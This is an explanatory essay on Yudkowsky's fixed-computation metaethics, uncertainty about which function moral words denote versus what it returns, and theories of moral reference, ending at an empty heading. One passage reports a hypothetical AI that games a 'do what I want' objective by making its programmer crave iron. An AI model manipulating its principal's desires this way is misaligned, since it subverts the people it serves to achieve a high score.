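# Not knowing which function moral words refer to, and not knowing what that function returns

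## Morality as a fixed computation

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, worked out a metaethical view in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. The series culminates in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), where he proposes that the word "right" refers to one particular computation, which takes in a situation or an act and returns a verdict. Human brains run this computation every day, but nobody can write it down. We will call this the fixed-computation view, and the computation the moral function.

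If the view is correct, someone who does not know whether an act is right may not know which computation the word "right" refers to. Or they may know which computation it is but not know what it returns for that act.

The view is an attempt to resolve an old difficulty, which Brad Thompson describes in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2006). A murderer cannot make his act moral by believing that it is. Slavery was wrong when many people thought it permissible, and it would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it. Moral properties therefore seem independent of what anyone believes about them. The obvious explanation is that rightness exists in the world apart from minds, but then it is hard to say what sort of thing it could be and how anyone could find out about it.

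Yudkowsky wants to keep the independence without the extra ingredient, and he uses arithmetic as his model. Imagine people whose brains automatically tag every group of objects with its remainder after division by five. A heap of 17 objects would look "remainder-2-ish" to them, and so would a pair, even if they had never learned to count. The heap does not have a remainder in the way that it has a weight, but the remainder of 17 is still 2 and not 3, and a person can get this right or wrong without knowing what procedure their brain follows. Yudkowsky takes rightness to be a similar property with a far longer procedure, which covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on through a very long list. The procedure also covers the moral arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. Someone's present values are then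 an approximation to what they would value after hearing all the arguments, so far as that idea is coherent. Working out those later values is called extrapolation.

### Two calculators

Ten days after that essay, Yudkowsky published a second attempt, *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), because he thought the philosopher Toby Ord's one-line summary was wrong. Ord's summary was "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed."

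Yudkowsky replies by comparing two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. One computes the sum of 2 and 3, while the other computes what it will itself display after those key presses. If a loose wire makes the first calculator display 6, it is wrong, because the sum is still 5. The second cannot be wrong in this way, because any number it displays, whether 5, 6 or 4,000, is the correct result of its computation.

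He argues that people resemble the adding calculator. Someone who is trying to do right is working on questions such as how to keep their friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, and the answers do not depend on what that person decides. If people were like the self-predicting calculator, any decision would be right because they made it, and deliberating would have no purpose.

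Yudkowsky objects to Ord's summary because it describes the self-predicting calculator, only with better information. Full information may well change what the speaker would attempt, but on this summary the act is still right because the speaker would attempt it. Yudkowsky's own version leaves out the speaker's decisions. In it, "I should do X" means that X answers the long question about saving people, having fun, controlling one's own life and the rest.

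He came to this subject from the practical problem of how to build an AI that does what is right, and he uses that problem to show that the distinction has consequences. Suppose a programmer tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want", and the AI ends up giving a world 20 points if the programmer weakly desires X and 20 units of X exist, 60 points if the programmer strongly desires Y and 30 units of Y exist, and zero if the programmer strongly desires Y but only X exists. If X is hard to obtain and Y is iron atoms, the AI gets its best score by making the programmer crave iron and then producing a great deal of it.

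Hardly anyone would call that a good future, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people don't judge futures by whether the brains in them get what they want. If people did, they would ask for an operation to make them want something easy to get. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people who take up ascetic philosophies do something similar. Another replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means to other things, not their ultimate values, but conceded that this would be very hard to test.

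Yudkowsky extends the comparison by imagining an adding calculator that tries to build a machine to give right answers. The calculator cannot copy its question into the machine, because it has no access to its own transistors and the question is extremely complicated, with no simple approximation. It also cannot tell the machine to output whatever the calculator outputs, since that would produce a self-predicting calculator. Its best hope is to build a machine that examines the calculator, finds the question in its circuits and answers it. Yudkowsky thinks people are in the same position with morality, because they use the moral function constantly but cannot print it out, just as they cannot list the neurons in their brains.

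Ord replied that he too thought the position in his summary was false, but he still wanted to know where each person's question comes from. He asked what that question would be for an imagined Mary whose values would change if she heard certain arguments.

### Functions of one argument and of two

The formal idea behind the calculators appears in an essay from June of the same year, Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). It starts from old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist, Fred, assumes that the monster will find her attractive, because she plainly is attractive. Fred has mistaken a function of two arguments for a function of one. Attractiveness in the two-place sense takes an admirer and an entity and returns a number:

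Sexiness(admirer, entity) → a number from 0 upwards

Fred leaves out the admirer and so expects the monster to agree with him.

Another way to repair the mistake, which Yudkowsky considers equally valid, is to say that the word does name a one-place function, but that Fred and the monster use different ones. Fred's is Sexiness_20934 and the monster's is Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, while a slime mould scores 3 on the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree on all these numbers. A full description of Sexiness_20934 would list curves, skin texture, clothing and the like, but would not mention Fred. Although it is a fact about Fred that he uses this function, what it returns for a given woman is a fact about her.

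Currying, a programming technique, connects the two forms. The function plus takes two numbers. Supplying only a 2 produces a new function that adds 2 to any number, so plus(2)(3) = 5. In the same way, supplying Sexiness with only its admirer, Fred, produces Sexiness_20934, which needs no further information about Fred.

A two-place version of "right" would be right(person, act), which looks up how that person chooses and applies it to the act. If someone slips Anna a pill that makes her want to kill people, this function returns "wrong" for killing when its input is Anna before the pill, and "right" when its input is Anna after it. Yudkowsky holds that "right" is a one-place function, right(act). It takes no person as input, so the pill does not change what it returns. Anna may well kill someone, but in that case, he writes in *The Meaning of Right*, something other than morality is controlling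 her actions.

People's wishes can still matter morally, because they can be among the features of a situation that the function takes into account. In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) tests whether a preference justifies a choice by asking whether a different choice would be right if the preference changed. Someone picks rocky road ice cream over almond praline because they like walnuts better than almonds. If they came to prefer almonds, it would be right for them to choose praline, so the justification for the choice depends on the preference. But if someone came to want to kill, that would not make killing right. A brain produces the judgement in both cases, but this doesn't make morality a question about brains, just as addition isn't a question about transistors even though transistors produce the calculator's 5.

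### What a word refers to, and what made it refer to that

Philosophers call an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation we describe with it. "Everest" is a rigid designator, but "the highest mountain on Earth" is not, because it would have referred to K2 if K2 had grown a kilometre taller. On the fixed-computation view, "right" is a rigid designator too. When we describe a world in which everyone has taken the pill, our word "right" still refers to the same function it refers to now.

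"Water" is a more useful example, since people used the word long before they knew what it referred to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different substance, XYZ. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* treats the question of whether Twin Earth has water as another case of currying. One concept takes a world and returns whatever clear, flowing stuff that world contains, so by this concept XYZ is water on Twin Earth. In the rigid use of "water", a speaker applies that concept to our Earth and keeps the result, H2O, when talking about Twin Earth, so there is no water there. Yudkowsky sees no point in arguing over which concept the word "really" expresses, provided that the speaker keeps track of the difference.

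The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, a page of his exchanges on the forum LessWrong, uses this kind of distinction to interpret Yudkowsky. He separates what a concept refers to from what fixes that reference. "Water" refers to H2O, and the description that fixed its reference was roughly "the clear stuff in the lakes around here". For "right", as Chappell understands the view, the speaker's idealised desires fix the reference, but the word refers to the content of those desires, not to the property of being desired. Most of our desires are not about our desires, so a rescue is right because the child lives, not because it satisfies somebody's wish for the child to live.

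This gives the view two steps. A reference-fixing rule, F, takes the facts about brains and usage, b, and gives back a function M. That function then takes a case, s, and gives back a verdict:

M = F(b), and the verdict is M(s)

At the first step, facts about brains determine which function "right" refers to. They matter at the second step only when they are part of the case being judged, as with the walnuts. When we ask whether killing would be right for Anna after the pill, we put the altered Anna into s and leave b unchanged.

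Yudkowsky has never been comfortable with the label. Chappell wrote that Yudkowsky "has misunderstood rigid designation", and Yudkowsky replied by restating his point that his moral statements were not meant to be about language use, or about human brains and desires. In this reply he agrees with Chappell on what "right" refers to, but he does not explain how the word came to refer to it.

### The charge of relativism

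Several early readers thought this was relativism under another name. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Allan Crossman cited a Wikipedia definition that says relativists believe there is no universal standard for assessing an ethical claim. He allowed that it may be an objective fact that an act is good by the function a particular person cares about, but said that nothing apart from the functions themselves makes one of them more correct than another. Under the next essay, a commenter named Roko counted about six billion different "rightnesses", one for each person on the planet.

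"My metaethics is real and objective, just not universal," Yudkowsky replied. By "objective" he means that he identifies "good" with facts such as whether a child got off the train tracks, which do not depend on what anyone believes or wishes. Roko complained that Yudkowsky had only written down his own beliefs and feelings and then claimed they were objective. Yudkowsky says "not universal" because he thinks no argument could persuade every possible mind. No moral argument would move an AI that wanted only to maximise the number of paperclips. He expects much more agreement among human beings, because they share most of their psychology, but he does not promise it. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it, the fair division is still a third each, though it may be impossible to convince him of that.

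The label "relativist" fits by Crossman's definition, at least if we count minds very unlike ours, but not if it means someone who thinks a moral claim becomes true when the speaker or the speaker's society believes it. Chappell raised a different worry, that two people with different functions could not even disagree about abortion. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the idea that a speaker, Bob in the example, can be mistaken about his own morality.

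### Three things a person may not know

Someone can be uncertain about what a fixed function returns because they haven't computed it. For example, the definition of pi settles every one of its digits, including the one at decimal place 10^100, which nobody has computed. Someone who had to bet on that digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities about a one in ten chance. This is called logical uncertainty, because the answer already follows from what the bettor knows, but the bettor has not done the calculation. Someone might similarly give each side of a coin hidden under a cup a one in two chance, but they could resolve that uncertainty by lifting the cup.

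*The Meaning of Right* applies the same division to morality. Someone who asks whether an event was right may discover that the child survived, which is a fact about the world. But even someone who already knows the state of the world may still have to apply the moral function to it, by working through a complicated argument or tracing consequences into the future. They then learn what the function returns, which Yudkowsky calls a logical fact. Often a moral question involves both kinds of fact. Yudkowsky describes a simple planning machine that searches backwards from situations in which a child lives and labels the actions that lead there. Whether "jump in the air" gets the label depends both on how the world is and on what the search procedure returns for a world like that.

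Add the question of which function is the moral one, and there are three things that a person in moral doubt may not know.

- **The case.** A cook wonders whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive and does not know whether lobsters feel pain. This is situational uncertainty, and what would settle it is a fact about lobsters.
- **The output.** A doctor has one ventilator and two patients. She knows everything relevant about both of them, and let us grant her a complete copy of the moral function as well. So many considerations bear on one another that she still has not worked out whom it favours. This is output uncertainty. Her position is that of the person betting on the digit of pi.
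- **The function.** A man promised his dying father that he would never sell the family house. Selling it now would help his children and hurt nobody alive. He does not know whether "right" refers to a function that counts a promise to the dead for its own sake or to one that counts only effects on the living. Both are candidate functions, meaning functions that might, for all he knows, be the moral function. What each returns is obvious enough. This is identification uncertainty.

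Even a thorough moral sceptic can usually rule out some candidates for the function that "morality" refers to. Yudkowsky recalls once believing that he knew nothing about morality, and he wishes he could have asked his younger self how he knew that morality did not mean doing whatever Emperor Ming says. Anyone who rejects that suggestion knows something about which function the word refers to.

Near the end of the essay he tells his readers that they cannot print out the rightness-function, and that even if they could, they would lack the computing power to search all the arguments it covers. The remark about computing power expresses output uncertainty. The remark about printing comes close to expressing identification uncertainty, with the qualification that anybody can identify the function in a trivial sense, as the one that "right" refers to or the one at work in their own brain. Before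 chemistry, people could identify water in a similar way by pointing at a lake, without being able to tell H2O from XYZ.

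## Dividing one moral doubt into its parts

Yudkowsky mentions two limits near the end of *The Meaning of Right*: we have no printout of the moral function, and we lack the computing power to search all the arguments it covers. Removing one limit would not remove the other, since a person with the printout might still lack the computing power, and a person with unlimited computing power would not know what to run without the printout. A person who doubts whether an act is right may have either problem or both, so it makes sense to ask how much of the doubt each one accounts for.

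Yudkowsky divides a moral fact into an empirical part and a logical part, but this does not settle which function moral words refer to, because he takes the procedure as given. In his example, a planning machine searches backwards from situations in which the child lives, and he does not ask whether it should start from something else.

Yudkowsky thinks the question of why this function and not some other is the right one has a trivial answer. The philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that, for any definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "that big function" are like two pointers to the same computation. Once we replace "good" with what it stands for, "Why is happiness good?" becomes the question of why happiness matches a list with happiness on it, which he compares to asking why 4 = 4. But he says we would need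 perfect empirical knowledge to write out both expressions in full and see that they are identical. Without that knowledge, a person can sensibly wonder which of several written-out functions her own word "right" refers to. On his view, facts about brains and usage would remove this identification uncertainty, but facts about the child on the tracks would not.

### One credence, two doubts

A small probability model can separate the two doubts. The model is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers but standard mathematics, and none of the writers discussed below proposed it.

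Nadia is deciding whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. When he could still decide for himself, he asked her never to do this. She knows all the relevant facts about him and the home, and she has two candidates for the moral function, which she thinks are equally likely. Candidate A depends only on how everyone's life would go from now on. Candidate B also depends heavily on what people asked for while they could still decide. Both are complicated, and she has worked through only some of the factors in each. So far she is 90% confident that A returns "right" for the move, and 20% confident that B does.

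Write w_i for her credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that candidate i is the moral function, and q_i for her credence that candidate i returns "right". To get p, her credence that the move is right, we multiply the two numbers for each candidate and add up the results:

p = Σ w_i q_i = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

We can measure the doubt in a credence p by its variance, p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Suppose Nadia had to state a credence, and her penalty were the square of its distance from the truth, counting "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. She would minimize her expected penalty by stating her actual credence, 0.55, and that expected penalty would equal the variance, 0.2475.

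The variance splits into two sums:

p(1 − p) = Σ w_i (q_i − p)² + Σ w_i q_i (1 − q_i)

The sum with the squared differences, 0.1225, is the amount of doubt that Nadia would lose, on average, by learning only which candidate is the moral function. The other sum, 0.125, is the average doubt that would remain. If she learned that A is the moral function, her credence would rise to 0.9, with a variance of 0.09. If she learned that it is B, her credence would fall to 0.2, with a variance of 0.16. The average of these two variances is 0.125.

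These figures are averages, and a particular discovery can increase a person's doubt. For example, someone might give a credence of 0.9 to a candidate that certainly returns "wrong" and 0.1 to a candidate that she has not worked out at all. Her variance is 0.0475, but it would rise to 0.25 if she found out that the unlikely candidate was the moral function.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same kind of split for machine classifiers, which assign an image or a medical scan to a category. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the formula for a single yes-or-no label Y. If Θ is the unknown probability that the label applies, then

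Var(Y) = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ)

where E stands for an average over the possible values of Θ. If we let Θ be the q of whichever candidate is the moral function, we get the two sums above. There is one difference in what the terms mean. For a classifier, E[Θ(1 − Θ)] represents chance in the data, and collecting more data will not reduce it. For Nadia it represents unfinished calculation. What A returns for the move is already fixed, and she could find it out by doing more work.

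The shares depend on how we measure doubt. Machine learning researchers have more often used entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, than variance. Measured by entropy, Nadia's doubt is 0.993 bits, and learning the function would remove 0.397 bits, or 40%, compared with 49% if we use variance. Sale and colleagues prefer variance, partly because entropy lacks some desirable properties. For example, if Nadia lowered both of her q's by 0.05, the candidates would disagree just as much as before, so we would expect learning the function to remove just as much doubt. With variance it does, but with entropy the amount removed drops to 0.390 bits.

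### The doubt that only both discoveries remove

Nadia might instead finish both calculations without finding out which candidate is the moral function. A and B have a 0.26 chance of agreeing, which would leave her with no doubt. They have a 0.74 chance of disagreeing, which would leave her at even odds, with a variance of 0.25. Her average remaining doubt is 0.74 × 0.25 = 0.185, so learning the outputs alone reduces her doubt by 0.0625.

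Learning the function alone removes 0.1225 of her doubt, and learning the outputs alone removes 0.0625. Together these make up 0.185 of her total doubt of 0.2475. The remaining 0.0625 is a joint part that goes away only when she learns both, because knowing what A and B return is less useful if she doesn't know which to follow. In general, learning the outputs alone removes Σ w_i² q_i(1 − q_i), and the joint part is Σ w_i(1 − w_i) q_i(1 − q_i).

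How much doubt each discovery removes therefore depends on which comes first. If Nadia identifies the function first, this removes 0.1225 and the calculation removes the other 0.125. If she does the calculations first, they remove 0.0625 and identifying the function removes the other 0.185. Identification therefore accounts for between 49% and 75% of her doubt, and the mathematics does not determine a single figure within that range.

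Engineers have the same difficulty when they ask which inputs to a simulation cause most of the variation in its results. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, describes two classical measures. The main effect of an input is the variance it explains by itself, and the total effect also includes the variance it produces jointly with other inputs. The main effects can add up to less than the whole variance, and the total effects can add up to more. A third measure, the Shapley effect, uses a rule from game theory to split each joint part equally among the inputs involved, so the shares add up to the whole variance. By this rule, identification gets a share of 0.15375, or 62% of Nadia's doubt, and the outputs get the other 38%. But the equal split is a convention. The main effect of identification, 0.1225, measures what Nadia would gain today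 from learning the function, while the total effect, 0.185, is the better figure if we assume she will finish her calculations anyway.

All of this assumes that the outputs of A and B are independent of each other and of which candidate is the moral function. The outputs are often not independent of each other, because candidates may share a long stretch of unfinished calculation. If there are ten equally likely candidates, each with a q of 0.5, and their outputs are independent, learning all ten outputs removes only 0.025 of the 0.25, since about half will give each answer. If all ten depend on a single unfinished step and will give the same answer, learning the outputs removes the whole 0.25. With Nadia's numbers, learning the outputs alone can remove anywhere from 0.0225 to 0.0725, depending on how the outputs are related.

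The other half, that the outputs are independent of which candidate is correct, matters even more. If a candidate returns something monstrous, a person may take this as evidence that it is not the moral function, so one discovery bears on both doubts. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that independent inputs give a unique decomposition, but that correlated inputs make the classical measures hard to interpret. Shapley effects still add up to the whole with correlated inputs, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that they cannot separate a joint effect from dependence between the inputs. Nadia's credence of 0.55 and the split into 0.1225 and 0.125 still hold without independence if we read q_i as her credence that candidate i returns "right" supposing that i is the moral function.

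### When doubt about the function matters

The table keeps the two candidates equally likely and changes only what Nadia thinks they return, again assuming independence.

| q for A and B | Credence p | Whole doubt | Removed by identification alone | Removed by outputs alone | Removed only by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
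| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both q's are 0.5, learning which candidate is the moral function leaves Nadia's credence about the move at 0.5. It becomes useful only after she has done some calculating. When the q's are 1 and 0, she has nothing left to calculate, and learning which candidate it is removes all her doubt. The man who promised his father never to sell the family house is in this position.

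When both q's are 1, Nadia has no doubt about the act, though she is as unsure about the function as before. A person may be considering hundreds of candidate functions, with no idea how to choose between them, and still be certain that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, because all of them return "wrong" for that act.

So we cannot tell how much identification matters to a question from how unsure someone is about the function. Compare two people who are each 90% confident that an act is right. The first has ten equally likely candidates and is 90% confident that each of them returns "right". Learning which function is the moral one would remove none of her doubt about the act. The second is 90% sure which function is the moral one. He knows that this function returns "right" and that the only alternative returns "wrong". He is much less unsure about the function than she is, but that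 uncertainty accounts for all of his doubt about the act.

For some purposes the source of the doubt makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a rule called My Favorite Option, under which a morally uncertain person chooses the option most likely to be right. The rule uses only p, so its advice to Nadia is the same in the second and third rows of the table. But the source of her doubt does affect where she should look for help, since more calculation is the only sensible place to start in the second row and would be wasted effort in the third.

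According to the entry, many philosophers reject the rule because it ranks an act with a 49% chance of being a moral atrocity above one with a 51% chance of being very slightly wrong. The model here also ignores how wrong an act is, because its candidates return only "right" or "wrong". If they instead returned numbers for how good or bad an act is, the variance would still split in the same way, but we would have to put the numbers from different candidates on a common scale. Philosophers have not agreed on how to do that, or on whether it is possible.

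### What counts as one candidate

The split also depends on how finely we divide the candidates. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) spread a person's credence over moral theories and allow a theory to be only partially specified. This is fine for working out what someone should do, but it can make one kind of doubt look like the other.

Suppose that what Nadia calls candidate A is really two functions, which weigh her father's comfort against her own health a little differently. She gives the first a credence of 0.45, and it certainly returns "right". She gives the second a credence of 0.05, and it certainly returns "wrong". Together they match her original 90% credence that A returns "right". Her credence in the move is still 0.55 and its variance 0.2475, but identifying the function now removes 0.1675 of that variance instead of 0.1225. Some of what looked like unfinished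 calculation was uncertainty about which function she had in mind. Dividing candidates more finely can increase the part of the doubt that comes from identification, but can never reduce it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson and Torpman treat two moral views as versions of one theory only if the views could never disagree about what to do. If we also identified each candidate function by its complete list of verdicts, anyone who didn't know one of the verdicts would be unsure which candidate she had in mind. Every doubt would then be about identification, and there would be no output uncertainty. To keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate, we have to identify candidates by their procedures, just as we can define pi as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter without listing its digits. The model therefore applies only to candidates that someone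 could in principle run. "Some function I haven't thought of yet" may deserve a large share of a modest person's credence, but it isn't a procedure, and any q she gives it is a guess about many functions at once.

### Adding the facts of the case

So far Nadia has known all the facts. The cook who wonders whether to boil a lobster alive doesn't know them all, so we need a third variable for the facts of the case. Each candidate function now has an output for every way those facts might turn out. In Goda's general decomposition, three independent variables give seven parts: one for each variable alone, one for each pair jointly, and one for all three together.

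The joint parts correspond to familiar predicaments. If one of the cook's candidates for the moral function counts animal suffering and the other ignores it, learning that lobsters feel pain changes the verdict only if the first candidate is the right one. Zoology alone therefore can't remove all of the cook's doubt, because he also needs to know which function is right. And if that function weighs the lobster's pain against the diners' pleasure in some complicated way, he may know both things and still have to calculate the verdict.

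Factual questions can also contain moral ones. Someone who asks whether lobsters feel pain may want to know whether they feel it in the sense that matters morally, and a complete account of the lobster's nervous system would not answer that question. To measure how much of the doubt is about the facts, we first have to state the factual question in terms that do not depend on the moral function.

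### Other ways of dividing moral uncertainty

Academic philosophers usually make only one distinction, between moral and factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. MacAskill and colleagues make much the same distinction with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money could do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Alice may not know which function "right" refers to, or she may know the function but not have worked out how much weight it gives to strangers. Their framework doesn't distinguish these two possibilities. It assigns her a credence in each theory and takes each theory's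 assessment of the options as given, which amounts to setting every q to 1 or 0.

LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty*, a wiki entry concerned with AI, also deals only with uncertainty about the function. It describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 units in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 in worlds where he did not. The agent has a reason to study history, because it would learn which utility function is correct. The entry requires that some conceivable observation could settle which function is correct. Someone who already has the function but has not finished computing its output needs to calculate rather than observe, so output uncertainty does not fit the definition well.

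*Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests replacing the term "moral uncertainty" with three narrower ideas. One, uncertainty about one's idealised values, covers both of Nadia's doubts without separating them. Another, metaethical uncertainty, would include doubt about whether the fixed-computation view is true. The third, having under-defined values, falls outside the model, because a person with such values may have no complete function to identify, however much she learns.

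Michael Aird (2020), in *Value uncertainty*, comes closer to the distinction. His present uncertainty is about which values a person has now. Several sets of values may fit the same behaviour, so he compares finding the right one to fitting a curve through data points. For example, Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue could mean that he valued losing, or just that he did not know how to win. This is identification uncertainty as an outside observer would face it, although Aird says that people can also be uncertain in this way about their own values. His idealised uncertainty is about what values someone would have after an ideal process of learning and reflection. He says that limited computing power might make this impossible to work out, which is output uncertainty, and that the ideal process is itself hard to specify, which is closer to identification uncertainty.

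Aird describes two more categories of uncertainty. Informational uncertainty is about how new facts, experiences or concepts would change a person's values. Someone who doesn't care about octopuses might start to care after learning about their neurology. On the fixed-computation view this could be situational uncertainty, since the function may have counted suffering all along. Predictive uncertainty is about what a person will in fact value later, including any changes caused by hormones or misinformation. On the fixed-computation view such changes, like Anna's pill, leave the moral function as it was.

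The closest typology is Kaj Sotala's *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* (2012). His descriptive uncertainty is about how to describe one's own values most accurately, given that nobody has conscious access to the processes that produce them. This is close to identification uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about whether one would change one's mind after learning more about the world. Intrinsic uncertainty occurs when different parts of the mind conflict, as when someone must choose between loyalty to a friend and the common good.

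A commenter suggested that the last kind would be better named "Not finished computing", which would make it a form of output uncertainty. Sotala resisted because the name implies that the conflict will eventually end, and he thought some conflicts might last unless a person removed part of their own mind. The commenter cited models of decision-making in the brain in which random fluctuation eventually settles even a perfectly balanced choice. Sotala replied that those models seem to predict only that a person will act, and that someone can act and still be torn about whether it was right. He said, for example, that he worked on preventing human extinction despite having strong intuitions that ending all life would be good because it would end suffering.

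If the commenter is right, a person in Sotala's position has one function and hasn't finished calculating its output, and we can assign a credence q to that output. If Sotala is right, the calculation may never produce a verdict, in which case q would not be a credence about anything. Aird treats a case like this as involving no uncertainty. In his example, Dana values both welfare and absolute respect for rights, so it would be a mistake for her to ask which of the two she "really" values.

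Another commenter on Sotala's post thought that he had confused how a doubt feels with what underlies it. Someone may feel deeply conflicted when one more fact would settle the matter, or may feel that they only lack a good description of their values when those values actually conflict. If this is correct, Nadia can't tell how her doubt divides from how it feels.

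## What determines which computation moral words refer to

Nadia gave equal credence to two candidates for the moral function. If candidate A is the moral function, something must make it so, just as something about our lakes and rivers makes "water" refer to H2O. In the formula M = F(b), the reference-fixing rule, F, determines the moral function, M, from facts about brains and usage, b.

Philosophers call a rule of this kind a metasemantics. For moral language, *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes it as a theory that predicts which properties moral words refer to in different possible scenarios. For "water", the rule might be to collect samples of what speakers call "water", find out what nearly all of them consist of, and return that substance. Speakers can use the word without being able to state the rule.

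The same brain can yield different moral functions under different rules. Even with a complete scan of her brain and a recording of everything she has ever said about right and wrong, Nadia could work out which candidate is the moral function only if she also knew F. Her identification uncertainty may therefore come from ignorance of b, which scientists could in principle remove, or from ignorance of F, which more scans and recordings would not remove.

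### The computation in the brain

*The Meaning of Right* begins by advising people who don't know what rightness is to ask how their brains label things "right". Yudkowsky points out that this is a purely factual question about how the mind works, not a moral one. The advice suggests the simple rule that a person's moral words refer to the computation her brain runs when she considers what she should do. The rule's only input is the workings of that one brain.

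But a brain runs many computations when someone considers what to do. A cashier works out how to take £20 from the till without his boss noticing, decides to do it, and feels all along that it is wrong. One process produced his decision and another produced the label "wrong", so the rule has to pick out the labelling process. That process also makes mistakes when people are tired or frightened, or when they stand to gain. A rule that copied every label would build these performance errors into the moral function, like a description of the adding calculator that included its loose wire. An observer may also be unable to tell the errors from the function by watching behaviour.

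The rule also has to specify when to examine the brain. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Tom McCabe asked what an AI should do if "the Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogrammed everyone, including the victims, to like murder. Should it follow people's old preferences or their new ones? Another commenter wanted everyone changed back, and said he would not take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe asked whether someone born in 1800 who travelled to our time could dismiss our arguments against slavery in the same way.

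If the rule depends only on people's opinions on some early date, the Dark Lords can't change the moral function, but abolitionists can't change a slaveholder's function either. Yudkowsky's solution is to include in the rule how a person's brain would respond to arguments. The slaveholder's brain in 1800 may already contain the dispositions that would lead him to condemn slavery after enough argument.

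### The property that regulates the word

The American philosopher Richard Boyd thinks that what a word refers to depends on how its use is causally connected to the world outside the speaker's head. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) quotes his rule that a word refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. For example, people learn rough tests for gold, pass on roughly true beliefs about it, and defer to experts in difficult cases. These mechanisms connect the word "gold" to the element, and Boyd says the element "regulates" the use of the word.

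Boyd extends this to moral words. He suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If people tend to stop praising a policy when they find that it leaves families ill and isolated, this is some evidence that the cluster regulates the word "good". Boyd's rule takes as input the history of a whole population's use of a word, together with whatever influenced that use. No individual speaker needs to understand goodness correctly, and a community can be badly wrong about it for a long time and still be referring to it.

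Boyd's rule gives bad results when the wrong things regulate how people use a word. Suppose that for 300 years a society's use of "right" responds mainly to what profits its landowners, because they run the courts and schools and correct anyone who disagrees. The rule then seems to imply that "right" in this society's language refers to what profits landowners, so that people who call serfdom right are correct. Boyd could answer that the serfs' misery also influences how people use the word, and that over time it may have more effect. But then whether "right" refers to something other than landowners' profit depends on whether history happens to go that way.

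### The property that fits the platitudes

Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, starts from what people already accept about morality. His view, analytical moral functionalism, uses a technique that the philosopher David Lewis developed for defining theoretical terms in science. We write all the platitudes about morality as one long sentence, T, and replace each moral word in it with a variable. The moral words then refer to whatever properties make the sentence true:

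⟨right, wrong, good⟩ = the ⟨x₁, x₂, x₃⟩ such that T(x₁, x₂, x₃)

For example, suppose T contains only three platitudes: nothing is both right and wrong, it is wrong to cause pain for no reason, and people who think an act is right are usually somewhat inclined to do it. After the replacement, we look for properties x₁ and x₂ such that nothing is both x₁ and x₂, causing pain for no reason is x₂, and people who think an act is x₁ are usually somewhat inclined to do it. If only one pair of properties fits, "right" refers to x₁.

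Many sets fit these three platitudes, and Horgan and Timmons argue that a full list of platitudes would still leave too many. Some platitudes only connect moral words with one another or state the logic of using them, such as the principle that what is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. Others have more substance, such as the platitude that right acts express equal concern and respect. Horgan and Timmons cite the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks we learn from such platitudes only that we are "in the ballpark of moral reasons". Nadia could accept every one of them and still not know whether A or B is the moral function.

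Jackson proposes that the platitudes of mature folk morality determine what moral words refer to. Mature folk morality is what common morality would become after people had debated it and resolved its conflicts. This longer list of platitudes might well fit only one function. But people might never stop disagreeing, which would leave no single list, or two communities might each settle on a different list.

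Horgan and Timmons raise this problem for a similar proposal by Peter Railton, who would write a "job description" for each normative word based on our whole theory of the world. If the description includes a particular moral theory, it ties the word to the standards of the people who hold that theory, but without one it fails to pick out any one property. Their later paper, *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth*, takes up the kind of view Jackson holds.

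### Mary's question and what it would become

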